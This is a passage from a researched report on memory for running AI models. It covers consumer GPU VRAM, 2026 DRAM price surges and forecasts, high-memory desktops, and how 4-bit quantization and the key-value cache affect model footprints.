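The 2026 surveys are harder to interpret. In July, 16 GB became the most common amount for the first time, at 25.9%. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, doubted that this reflected real purchases, because the individual cards at the top of the list had 8 or 12 GB. October's figures, reported by the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН in *Steam розкрив, на яких відеокартах грають користувачі у 2026 році* (2026), were similar to July's, but the pattern reversed in November. The table's October shares for 12 and 24 GB are calculated from the monthly changes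 that IT之家 lists.

| VRAM | November 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 33.4% | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 19.2% | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 8.1% | 26.4% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 2.2% | 5.4% | 2.3% |

A change in measurement is a more likely cause of November's shift than the rapid spread of new mainstream cards, which IT之家 credits, because nine percent of Steam's users cannot have given up 16 GB cards within a month. Lilly guessed that the survey was counting graphics units built into processors, which borrow the computer's main memory, or was mistaking main memory for VRAM. Valve had already acknowledged early in 2026 that it had misreported the VRAM of some cards, as PC Gamer noted, and had begun reporting whichever of a PC's graphics units had the most. On a PC with a modest graphics card, that rule could select the built-in unit and its borrowed memory.

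The November 2025 figures look sound by comparison. Cards that come only with 16 GB add up to about 6% of PCs, close to the 8.1% reported for all 16 GB cards. The 16 GB share has probably risen since, but it isn't clear by how much. In every survey not affected by the anomaly, 8 GB is the most common amount by a wide margin.

Old cards also stay in use for years. In October 2026 the RTX 3060 from 2021 and the RTX 5070 from 2025 tied as the most common models, each in 3.78% of PCs. Both have 12 GB. Even if a new generation doubled the VRAM of every card, most gamers would not have one until several years later.

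The next generation of gaming GPUs has no confirmed release date. Wccftech's *AI Has Taken Over the Consumer GPU Market* (2026) lists delays based on rumour and inference, and notes that no manufacturer has disclosed them. NVIDIA did not unveil its expected RTX 50 Super cards, which were supposed to have more VRAM, at the CES trade show in January 2026. Wccftech expected them in 2027 and AMD's next generation, RDNA 5, in the second half of that year. It gives inconsistent dates for NVIDIA's RTX 60 series, placing it around the same time as RDNA 5 in one passage and later than the original 2027–2028 window in another.

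Wccftech also relays a rumour of a card more powerful than the RTX 5090, but gives no memory size. NVIDIA reportedly prefers to build the models that earn the most profit per gigabyte of memory, which would give it little reason to add VRAM to cheaper cards. The RTX 5090 itself has become much more expensive. УНІАН gives its lowest US price as $9,400, nearly five times the $1,999 launch price, though that is one outlet's figure and retail prices were changing quickly.

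### High-memory desktops

A few desktop computers that cost several thousand dollars have much more memory than any gaming card. They use unified memory, so the graphics unit can hold a model many times larger than would fit in 32 GB. Apple's Mac Studio with an Ultra chip has the most. NVIDIA's DGX Spark and small computers built around AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips usually have 128 GB, though Multiplayer.it's *DGX Spark* (2026) gives 192 GB as the maximum for the AMD systems.

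Apple cut the maximum memory of the Mac Studio twice in the first half of 2026. In March it stopped selling the 512 GB version and raised the price of the upgrade from 96 to 256 GB from $1,600 to $2,000 (MacRumors, 2026). By early May it had also dropped the 256 GB version, leaving a maximum of 96 GB. According to MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options* (2026), Apple also dropped the 32 and 64 GB versions of its smaller Mac mini, leaving a maximum of 48 GB. Demand from people who run models at home was part of the cause. Tom's Hardware reported that demand from users of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, had helped stretch delivery times from six days to six weeks.

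The large configurations returned with the new M5 Ultra chip at much higher prices. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) lists the cheapest 512 GB machine at $22,299, with delivery in late November or early December. The upgrade from 96 to 512 GB now costs $15,500, up from $4,000 in 2025. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found a smaller increase at 256 GB, from $7,499 to $11,299 for similar machines.

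NVIDIA's prices rose as well. ASCII.jp's *NVIDIA、64GB版「DGX Spark」約79万円から 128GB版の発売時より高価格に* (2026) reports that the 128 GB DGX Spark went from $3,999 at launch to $4,699 in February 2026 and $6,950 in October. NVIDIA then announced a version with half the memory, 64 GB, starting at $4,999, which is $1,000 more than the 128 GB version's launch price. AMD's systems cost less. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, lists one small computer with 128 GB at $3,650.

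| Machine | Memory | Earlier price | Price in late 2026 | Late 2026 price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, Ultra chip | 512 GB | $9,499 | $22,299 | $44 |
| Mac Studio, Ultra chip | 256 GB | $7,499 | $11,299 | $44 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | $3,999 | $6,950 | $54 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 64 GB | not on sale | $4,999 | $78 |
| Small PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | not given | $3,650 | $29 |
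| Small PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 64 GB | not given | $2,349 | $37 |

Shops may charge more than these prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* reports that 128 GB systems with NVIDIA's chip typically sell for $7,000 to $9,000. It also suggests that some buyers may not mind less memory, because capable models such as Qwen 3.8 27B now fit in 32 GB, though with limited room for text.

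These machines are slower than gaming cards. The DGX Spark's memory bandwidth is 273 GB per second, less than a sixth of the RTX 5090's. NVIDIA rates the 128 GB version for models of up to 200 billion parameters, whose weights take 100 GB at 4 bits. A conventional model of that size could produce at most 2.7 tokens per second, though a mixture of experts of the same size could run considerably faster.

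### Growth beside that of models

Doubling times make it possible to compare devices with models:

**doubling time = years between two measurements ÷ log₂(later size ÷ earlier size)**

The device rows below end in the year when a product first reached the larger size, except for the phone average and the GeForce "60" card. This makes device memory appear to grow faster than it has, because several products have not gained any since. For example, the M5 Max chip in the 2026 Mac Studio still supports at most 128 GB, the same as the best MacBook Pro of 2023.

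| What is measured | Earlier size | Later size | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average phone sold | 7.4 GB, December 2024 | 8.4 GB, December 2025 | 5.5 years |
| Phone with the most memory | 6 GB, 2016 | 24 GB, 2023 | 3.5 years |
| MacBook Air, standard memory | 8 GB, 2016 | 16 GB, 2024 | 8.5 years |
| MacBook Pro, maximum | 16 GB, 2016 | 128 GB, 2023 | 2.3 years |
| GeForce flagship | 11 GB, 2017 | 32 GB, 2025 | 5.1 years |
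| GeForce "60" card | 6 GB, 2016 | 8 GB, 2025 | 21 years |
| Mac Studio, maximum | 128 GB, 2022 | 512 GB, 2025 | 1.5 years |
| Typical open-weight flagship model | 390 billion parameters, late 2024 | 1 trillion, late 2026 | 1.5 years |
| Largest leading open-weight model | 405 billion parameters, 2024 | 2.8 trillion, 2026 | 0.7 years |

The Mac Studio is the only device whose memory kept up with the footprint of the typical flagship model, and it did so only until 2025. In 2026 Apple cut its maximum memory to 96 GB, then restored it to 512 GB at more than twice the 2025 price.

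The largest open model needs more consumer devices to hold it now than in 2022. When BLOOM came out in July 2022, its 176 billion parameters took 88 GB at 4 bits, which fit in four RTX 3090s or one 128 GB Mac Studio. Kimi K3, released four years later, needs 44 RTX 5090s, or three 512 GB Mac Studios that together cost about $67,000.

Growth in device memory also does little to shorten the lag before a capability reaches consumer devices. Device memory that doubles every five years grows by about 15% a year. In the earlier example with invented numbers, that growth shortens the lag by about two months, from two years with constant device memory to 1.8 years. Even this assumes that device memory keeps growing at its past rate, and IDC expects the memory shortage to last through 2026 and probably well into 2027.

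## DRAM prices and the memory shortage

DRAM sold for an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, up from an earlier 20 to 30 cents, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The main cause of the increase is the construction of AI data centers, which compete with phones and laptops for the output of the same few manufacturers. Some forecasters expect prices to start falling by early 2028, while two of the three largest memory makers expect shortages to last into 2028 or until 2030.

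### How far prices have risen

Phone makers, PC brands and cloud companies buy DRAM in bulk at contract prices, which they usually negotiate with the manufacturers each quarter. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so $1.90 per gigabit is $15.20 per gigabyte.

TrendForce tracks the contract price of conventional DRAM, which is all DRAM except HBM. The electronics news site Evertiq reports TrendForce's figures in *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), *DRAM prices surge* (2026) and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The last column shows the midpoints compounded.

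| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Status of figure | Price, with Q3 2025 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | up 45–50% | reported | 1.5 |
| Q1 2026 | up 93–98% | reported | 2.9 |
| Q2 2026 | up 58–63% | forecast | 4.6 |
| Q3 2026 | up 13–18% | estimate | 5.3 |
| Q4 2026 | up 10–15% | forecast | 6.0 |

Press reports give larger increases. IT之家 (2026) lists about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and 20% for the fourth, which would make the total rise nearly ninefold. In both series, the increases slow after the spring. IT之家 attributes this to already high prices, consumers' weaker purchasing power and price caps in long-term contracts. Those caps now cover nearly half of purchases by volume, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on TrendForce's data.

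DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier in the third quarter, to nearly $200 billion, and bit shipments rose about 4% from the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). These growth rates can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. TrendForce estimates that revenue grew 24.5% from the second quarter to the third. With 4% more bits, that implies average prices rose about 20%, so higher prices account for most of the quarterly growth.

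PC memory costs more than average. According to TechRadar, the contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 ($3 per gigabit) in September 2026.

### How data centers raise the price of a phone's memory

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, so a phone maker has few alternatives if one supplier's price is too high. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, or 87% between them, according to TrendForce. The Chinese maker CXMT is the only sizeable rival. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows CXMT's share rising from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter, and the share slipped to 9% in the third.

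AI first raised demand for HBM, the memory in data-center GPUs. By 2026 the demand had spread to ordinary server memory, because companies were using more of their computing to run models than to train them. Much of the new work involves agents, in which a model carries out long tasks using other software that runs on CPUs. Counterpoint estimates that AI data centers used to install four GPUs for every CPU and now install two. Each CPU socket in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. Longer texts and larger key-value caches also increase demand for memory.

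HBM, DDR5 and graphics DRAM compete for the same production lines. In Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), TrendForce notes that HBM and DDR5 draw on the same capacity. HBM also needs considerably more silicon per gigabit, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), so each production line that switches to HBM reduces the total number of gigabits produced. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reports that graphics DRAM, the memory on gaming cards, became more expensive even as demand softened, because it is made with similar technology to DDR5.

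Manufacturers have good reason to serve data centers first. In mid-2025, HBM3e, then the leading type of HBM, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5. Ordinary server memory later rose in price so quickly that it became more profitable than HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. HBM prices had lagged because makers set them once a year. Makers can now demand more for HBM by threatening to use the capacity for server modules instead. TrendForce expects this to multiply HBM contract prices in 2027, according to *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) on its price-tracking site, DRAMeXchange. Phone memory competes with both products for manufacturing capacity.

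Cloud companies accepted steep price increases to secure their supply, and other buyers had to do the same or go without. In the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast increases of about 90% for phone memory and more than 100% for PC memory, both records, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). Samsung, which both makes memory and uses it in its phones, made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, while its phone and network division lost money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, though he later complained that people had taken the remark out of context.

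TrendForce puts the shortfall for 2026 at only 1 to 2%, but even a small shortfall can multiply prices, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose manufacturers produce 100 units of memory, half for data centers and half for consumer devices. The next year they produce 110, and data centers take 70 at almost any price. That leaves 40 units for consumer devices, a fifth less than before, so the price has to rise until device makers want no more than 40. Memory is a modest part of the cost of an expensive phone, so the price must rise a long way before people buy fewer phones or manufacturers put less memory in each. Phone and PC shipments did fall by about 20%, according to TechRadar.

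The increase affects cheap phones most. Memory for a phone with 4 GB costs $8 at 25 cents per gigabit and $61 at $1.90 per gigabit, and $61 is about two fifths of the price of a $150 phone. IDC counted more than 360 million phones sold for less than $150 in 2025 and expects many manufacturers to abandon that price range or cut specifications.

Memory supply responds slowly to high prices because a new factory takes years to build and equip. TrendForce expects factories opening in 2027 to increase production only in the second half of that year and to add substantial output in 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can get more from existing factories by moving to newer production processes and switching lines between products less often.

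### What the memory for a model costs

The price per gigabit gives the cost of holding a model:

**memory cost = gigabytes × 8 × price per gigabit**

| Memory | At $0.25 per gigabit | At $1.90 (average, Q3 2026) | At $3.00 (PC chips, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB, a typical phone | $16 | $122 | $192 |
| 32 GB, the largest gaming card | $64 | $486 | $768 |
| 1.4 TB, the weights of Kimi K3 at 4 bits | $2,800 | about $21,000 | about $34,000 |

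These are contract prices for chips. Retail buyers also pay for the circuit board, assembly, and the margins of the device maker and the shop. Apple's upgrade from 96 to 512 GB on the Mac Studio, for instance, costs about $37 per gigabyte, roughly two and a half times the average contract price.

Retail prices also lag behind contract prices. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32 GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in the US in late November 2026 and was still getting more expensive. Its chips alone would have cost $768 at September's contract price. Shops were probably still selling kits made with chips bought earlier at lower contract prices, in which case retail prices have further to rise even if contract prices level off.

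Storing a billion parameters at 4 bits costs $7.60 at the 2026 average price and $1.00 at 25 cents per gigabit. A phone maker could once buy 8 GB of memory for $16, much more than a 4-billion-parameter model needs. The same $16 now buys about 1 GB, which is too little for the model's weights alone.

Smaller models can eventually offset the price rise. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the memory for its weights at 4 bits would cost about $13,700 at the 2026 price, while the memory for Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well on two tests, would cost $205. If the memory needed for a given capability shrinks fourfold a year, as assumed in the earlier example, the rise from 25 cents to $1.90 cancels about a year and a half of progress. This delays when people can afford the memory for that capability, but it doesn't change whether a model fits on a device they already own.

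### The long fall in prices and the gluts

For about half a century, the price of a gigabyte of memory fell roughly tenfold every five years. At the pace since about 2010, a tenfold fall would take around 14 years. One reason is that DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and engineers have found it increasingly hard to make those capacitors smaller.

At the slower rate, DRAM prices fall about 15% a year, so a manufacturer with a fixed memory budget can buy about 18% more memory each year. Several kinds of consumer device gained memory at a similar pace before 2026, roughly as expected if manufacturers had kept their memory spending constant.

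At the post-2010 rate of decline, prices would take 12 years to fall from $1.90 per gigabit back to 25 cents. They could fall much faster, because most of the recent increase is profit rather than higher manufacturing cost. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts the three large makers' expected operating income from DRAM at about $1.7 trillion for 2026 to 2028, and their free cash flow in 2026 at about 65% more than in the entire previous decade.

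Past booms have ended in gluts because high prices lead every manufacturer to expand at about the same time, and the new factories open a few years later. A memory factory costs a great deal even when idle, so its owner keeps producing while prices fall, sometimes to below cost. The gluts of the late 2000s and early 2010s bankrupted Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, which is partly why so few makers remain.

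According to Kundu's *The memory boom is back*, the last boom of comparable scale ran from 2017 to 2019 and also came from the expansion of cloud data centers. Counterpoint puts the 2018 peak for server modules at about $1 per gigabit, roughly half the 2026 average for all DRAM. Prices fell steeply in 2019. They collapsed again within a few months in 2022, after the pandemic boom, according to Digitec's *Trendforce*.

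### Whether prices fall in 2028

TrendForce expects this boom, like the others, to end in falling prices. At a conference in Seoul on 18 November 2026, it forecast that average prices would rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, those increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* (2026) describes TrendForce's main scenario, in which prices are flat in the second half of 2027 and fall across all product types from the first quarter of 2028.

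TrendForce's reasons include that consumer electronics companies can't afford further price increases and that Chinese cloud companies began cutting their server memory orders in the fourth quarter of 2026, though North American companies bought most of what they gave up. TrendForce also cites the expectation of stricter data-center policy after the US midterm elections, limits on electricity supply, tighter US export controls on AI chips, and the possibility that NVIDIA will lend less to smaller cloud companies. New factories would also add supply. In its more pessimistic scenario for manufacturers, server makers run down their stocks and prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027.

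GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu expects the contract price to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and halve to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* (2026). The memory for a 32 GB device would then cost $256. Pu's forecast allows for a decline of 25 to 75%, which would put that cost between $384 and $128. Even the largest decline would leave the price at 50 cents per gigabit, twice the 25 cents in the table above. Jason Chen, chief executive of Acer, which buys memory for its PCs, has accused memory manufacturers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026).

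Memory manufacturers expect the shortage to last for years. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September 2026 that the market would be considerably tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, citing the complexity of modern production and the time needed to build factories. The market research firm IDC said in February 2026 that it did not forecast a return to 2025 prices. TechInsights argues that long-term contracts may make this cycle milder than earlier ones, with profits settling at a higher level.

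Counterpoint's forecast falls between the two. It expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027, and its research director, MS Hwang, thinks they will remain high that year because the main new factories won't open until 2028.

Part of the disagreement comes from timing and definitions, as Digitec points out. Micron and SK hynix spoke in September and October, before the signs of weaker demand that TrendForce relies on had become clear. They were also describing the whole memory market, including HBM, whereas TrendForce's scenarios cover conventional DRAM. Supply can stay tight while price increases shrink, but falling prices from early 2028 are hard to reconcile with a market tighter in 2028 than in 2026. The manufacturers also have a stronger negotiating position when customers believe in a long shortage.

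TrendForce has no such interest, but its record in this cycle is poor. It first forecast a price increase of 8–13% for the last quarter of 2025, then 18–23%, and finally reported 45–50%. For the next quarter, its figure rose from 55–60% to 90–95% and finally to 93–98%. In May 2026, TrendForce raised its estimate of the 2026 memory market, including flash storage, from $552 billion to $889 billion in *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026). On 6 November it expected price increases to accelerate in early 2027, but twelve days later it forecast that they would slow. Because TrendForce underestimated the rise, it may also be wrong about when it will end.

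Reports on current supply also conflict. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters, while TrendForce expects total output to keep growing. Both could be right if the sources meant the supply left for customers without long-term contracts.

Contract prices seem more likely than not to fall during 2028, since new factories are due then and earlier booms ended when new factories added supply. How far prices would fall is much less certain, and consumers would not benefit for several more months. Manufacturers also choose a device's memory well before it goes on sale, so cheaper chips in 2028 might not lead to devices with more memory until 2029.

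### Higher costs for large models too

Expensive memory also raises the cost of running large models in data centers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending will grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory and flash storage will account for 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory and storage, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory and storage. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027. Cloud companies may well refuse to spend this way. TrendForce notes that some already had negative free cash flow in 2026, and it has since lowered its forecast for 2027 memory revenue.

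HBM4, the new generation of HBM, could cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to a TrendForce estimate reported by EconoTimes. At those prices, the memory for Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits would cost between $34,000 and $62,000. A data center can serve many people from one copy of the weights, so the cost shared among a thousand users would be $34 to $62 each, whereas someone who runs the model at home has to pay for all the memory. Higher prices therefore affect people who run large models locally more than the companies that serve those models.

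Data centers can share a model's weights among users, but each conversation needs its own key-value cache. At $4 per gigabit, the cache for a million-token conversation with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash takes up about $28 worth of HBM. High memory prices therefore give developers more reason to shrink the cache.

Shortages may also reduce the memory on each data-center chip. IT之家 relays a report that NVIDIA is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra GPU. The same supply of DRAM chips would then be enough for 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory, although each gigabit would cost 10 to 20% more to make. A group of linked GPUs could hold only a smaller model than planned.

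These pressures have opposite effects on the lag between the frontier and consumer devices. In the earlier example, the lag was 1.8 years when device memory grew 15% a year. If expensive memory stopped that growth but also led developers to shrink their models fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the lag would be 1.7 years.

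## Storing each parameter in fewer bits

Developers can shrink a model without removing any parameters by storing each one in fewer bits, a conversion called quantization. Going from 16 to 4 bits saves a little less than three quarters of the memory, usually with a small loss of quality. However, several of the largest open-weight models already come as 4-bit files, and quantizing a trained model much below 4 bits damages its quality. Quantization can therefore save less additional memory than it could a few years ago.

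### How quantization works

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so software cannot store a weight such as 0.35 in 4 bits directly. It splits the weights into small groups, picks one scale for each group, divides every weight by that scale and rounds the result to the nearest of the 16 values. To use a weight, the processor multiplies the stored value by the scale.

According to AMD, MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, divides weights into groups of 32 and gives each group a scale that is a power of two. Before scaling, the allowed values are 0 and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the largest weight in a group is 0.35, the smallest scale that brings it within range is 1/16, or 0.0625, and four of the group's weights then come out as follows.

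| Original weight | Divided by 0.0625 | Rounded | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5.60 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.5 | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.5 | −0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

One unusually large weight makes rounding less accurate for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 2.8, the scale would have to be 0.5, and the last three weights in the table would all become zero. Smaller groups limit this error but need more scales. MXFP4 uses an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight in total. NVIDIA's rival format, NVFP4, has a scale for every 16 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training* adds that these scales are 8-bit decimal numbers, which can fit a group more closely than powers of two.

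The error grows quickly as the bits run out. For evenly spaced values:

**average squared error ≈ (range ÷ (2^bits − 1))² ÷ 12**

By this formula, the squared error is 4.6 times as large at 3 bits as at 4 bits, and 25 times as large at 2 bits as at 4. At 8 bits, the squared error is 1/289 of its value at 4 bits.

### Rounding after training or during it

Anyone who has downloaded a model can quantize it, because the procedure needs only the trained weights and sometimes a little sample text. NVIDIA's *How Quantization Aware Training Enables Low-Precision Accuracy Recovery* (2025) calls this post-training quantization and describes it as the most common way to compress a model for use.

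In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training, measures how well the rounded model does and applies the corrections to a high-precision copy. Over many steps, the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm. Google used this method for Gemma 3 in 2025 and reported that it cut the loss in text-prediction quality at 4 bits by 54%. According to SemiAnalysis' page *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI trained that model this way starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

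Developers can also train models at low precision from the start. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports that 8-bit training matches the accuracy of 16-bit training if the developer rounds carefully. At 4 bits, Tom's Hardware describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 10 trillion tokens, with results close to those of an 8-bit version. Models described as trained at 4 bits can still use higher precision in some parts. Raschka points out that when NVIDIA pretrained its much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, it kept the final 16 layers and several other parts at higher precision.

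### Amazon Ergo's three files

Amazon publishes Ergo, its 1.1-trillion-parameter model, at three precisions, so anyone can check the footprint formula against the actual file sizes. The sizes below come from eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*.

| Precision | Formula | Published file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.20 TB | 2.22 TB | 1% |
| 8 bits (MXFP8) | 1.10 TB | 1.17 TB | 6% |
| 4 bits (MXFP4) | 550 GB | 626 GB | 14% |

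The scales explain part of the excess, and weights left at 16 bits probably explain the rest. All three sizes fit a model of 1.11 trillion parameters in which about 98% are quantized in groups of 32 and 2% stay at 16 bits. The 4-bit file would then consist of about 543 GB of 4-bit weights, 34 GB of scales and 50 GB of 16-bit weights. This split is inferred from the sizes, but another published number supports it. The Hugging Face page where Amazon offers the 4-bit version lists 598 billion parameters, about half the true number. The site probably counts each byte of 4-bit weights as one parameter, although it holds two. With this split, that would give a count of about 600 billion.

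Which parts of Ergo stay at 16 bits cannot be determined from the sizes. Kimi K3's published configuration lists the parts that do: the attention parts, the shared experts (those that work on every token), the one layer without experts, the output layer and the components that process images. Only the routed experts, which are switched on for some tokens and not others, are stored in fewer bits. They hold nearly all of the parameters in a mixture of experts, so a developer can keep the rest at 16 bits with little extra memory. lightseekorg's *Inkling-MXFP4*, which volunteers made by compressing Thinking Machines Lab's large open model Inkling after its release, uses the same approach.

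The actual saving from 16 to 4 bits is therefore 3.5-fold for Ergo. It is smaller for Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 3.3-fold (from 1.1 TB to 331 GB, according to NVIDIA's *Quantization*), because NVFP4 has more scales and NVIDIA kept some parts at 8 bits.

### What the lost bits cost

Storing parameters in 8 bits costs a model little or no accuracy. In *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?*, Kurtic, Marques and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. They found no loss with an 8-bit floating-point format and a 1 to 3% loss with 8-bit integers. Storing only the weights as 4-bit integers did about as well as using 8-bit integers.

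Results for current large models at 4 bits come mostly from the companies that publish the models. NVIDIA says the 4-bit Nemotron 3 Ultra matches the 16-bit version on nearly every benchmark. FriendliAI reproduces the model card for a 4-bit Inkling-Small, which lists the scores for each test.

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, exact calls (using software tools) | 76.54% | 76.76% | +0.22 |
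| BFCL, average over live categories | 76.56% | 71.01% | −5.55 |
| MMAU (understanding audio) | 75.5% | 76.3% | +0.80 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 89.19% | 87.98% | −1.21 |

The GPQA change amounts to 12 fewer correct answers out of 990, which is within the range of chance. The 5.55-point drop is the largest change in the table, but that score weights every category equally, so a few answers in a small category can change it a lot. The count of exact calls, which covers 1,351 cases, hardly changed. Still, an agent depends on its tool calls, so a user would want that test repeated before trusting the 4-bit version to make them.

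How much quality a model loses below 4 bits depends on whether the developer trains it for that precision. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models at precisions from 1 to 4 bits. The trained weights stayed close to the originals at 3 bits and above but changed drastically at 2 bits and below. At those lower precisions the model has to learn a different solution, so rounding the original weights is not enough. A hobbyist can round a downloaded model to 4 bits on a home computer, but making a good 2-bit version takes training data and many GPUs.

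Rounding does more damage to models trained on more data per parameter. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Precision* by training over 465 small models on different amounts of data and then rounding them. Past a certain point, more training made the rounded model worse. A likely reason is that extra training packs more information into the same weights, so an error in any of them destroys more. The exact point where more training becomes harmful may not carry over to commercial models, because the largest models in the study had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 26 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model. Developers train small models on the most data per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 per parameter. Very low precision is therefore likely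 to do the most damage to models that fit on a phone.

Native low-bit models are trained with low-precision weights instead of being rounded after training. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) has about 2 billion parameters, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. A parameter with three possible values needs about 1.58 bits, so the weights take about 0.4 GB. In Microsoft's tests, the model scored close to Qwen2.5 1.5B, a conventional model that takes 3 GB at 16 bits. The fairer comparison is with the same Qwen model at 4 bits, which takes about 0.75 GB, a little under twice as much as BitNet. Microsoft demonstrated this saving on a model about 1/1,400 the size of Kimi K3.

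### How much is left to gain

Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Ergo are all available from their developers at 4 bits. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that 4 bits is Ergo's default. NVIDIA also lists two smaller models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at 4 bits among the models for its DGX Spark desktop.

Other developers still publish larger files. The *SGLang AMD Cookbook* (jhinpan, 2026), a guide to running open models, lists GLM-5 at 8 bits and Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, as a 752 GB download, or nearly two bytes per parameter. MiniMax M3 stores its experts at 8 bits, according to SGLang's *MiniMax M3*. Owners of consumer devices can convert such models to 4 bits themselves, so they would save little memory if developers published 4-bit files. The estimate of 44 gaming cards for Kimi K3 already assumed 4 bits, and adding the scales alone raises it to 47.

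If Amazon stored Ergo at 2 bits per weight instead of 4, with the same groups of 32 and the same 2% of weights at 16 bits, the file would shrink from 626 to about 355 GB, a factor of 1.8. It would still fill 12 gaming cards. In the earlier example, where the memory needed for a given capability shrinks fourfold a year, a factor of 1.8 brings a capability to a device about five months sooner. This gain comes only once, and it assumes that the 2-bit version performs as well as the 4-bit one, which the research on heavily trained models makes doubtful.

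### The key-value cache

When the weights are stored at 4 bits, the cache takes a larger share of the memory. In the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter model on a 32 GB gaming card, 4-bit weights leave 17 GB free. Under the same assumption about the cache, that is enough for 52,000 to 130,000 tokens stored at 16 bits, not counting working space.

A chat rarely gets that long, but an agent's context soon does, because the model has to keep every file the agent opens, every tool result and all of the agent's reasoning. If each step adds 4,000 tokens, the card would be full after 13 to 32 steps. Old reasoning can't always be discarded, since Kimi K3 requires the software to keep it from one tool call to the next.

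Storing the cache at 8 bits doubles those numbers. NVIDIA does this for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Vultr, a cloud provider, notes that operators can choose the cache's precision separately from that of the weights, but warns that some designs may not benefit because they compress the cache in another way.

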